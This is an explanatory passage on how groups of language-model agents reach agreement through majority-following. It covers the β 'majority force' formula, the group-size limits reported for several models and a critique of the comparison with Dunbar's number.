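Let m be the share of agents with the first opinion minus the share with the second. For nearly all the models, the probability of choosing the first opinion was close to

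P(m) = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1]

Here β, the majority force, measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. At β = 0, the agent picks either opinion with equal probability. At β = 1, when the group is almost evenly split, P(m) is about ½(1 + m), which is the first opinion's share of the group, so the agent is about as likely to join the majority as if it copied one member at random. When β is above 1, it joins the majority of a nearly even group more often than random copying would. If 30 of 50 agents hold the first opinion, m is 0.2, and an agent with β = 3 chooses that opinion 77 per cent of the time.

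Complete agreement requires a stronger force β in larger groups. Even when everyone agrees, each agent still picks the other opinion with a probability of about e^(−2β). In a group of N agents, the expected number of dissenters is about N × e^(−2β), which falls below one when β exceeds (ln N)/2. This threshold is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

For most models, β also fell as groups grew, so each of these models had a group size beyond which agreement became very slow. De Marzo and colleagues estimated this size at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still coordinated in groups of 1,000. They compare these sizes with Dunbar's number, an estimate that people can maintain about 200 personal relationships.

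The comparison is doubtful because maintaining relationships is a different task from reading a list of votes. A person shown 1,000 current opinions and asked to pick one could probably follow the majority as well. A later title for the paper, listed in the references of *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026), describes the result more exactly, with the agents coordinating "via majority-following".

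Following a visible majority is much easier than coordinating with a stranger. Each agent can see from the list which opinion is ahead and can change its mind later. Ashery and colleagues' agents saw less, but they still had the results of earlier meetings. When Alice meets an unknown Bob for one round of Cat and Dog, she has no list of opinions and no earlier results.

Even with a list, she would sometimes be wrong to follow the majority, because a code that 60 per cent of Bobs share is still too uncommon to use. In the tests with strangers, the language models often chose a code without good evidence that it was even the more common one.
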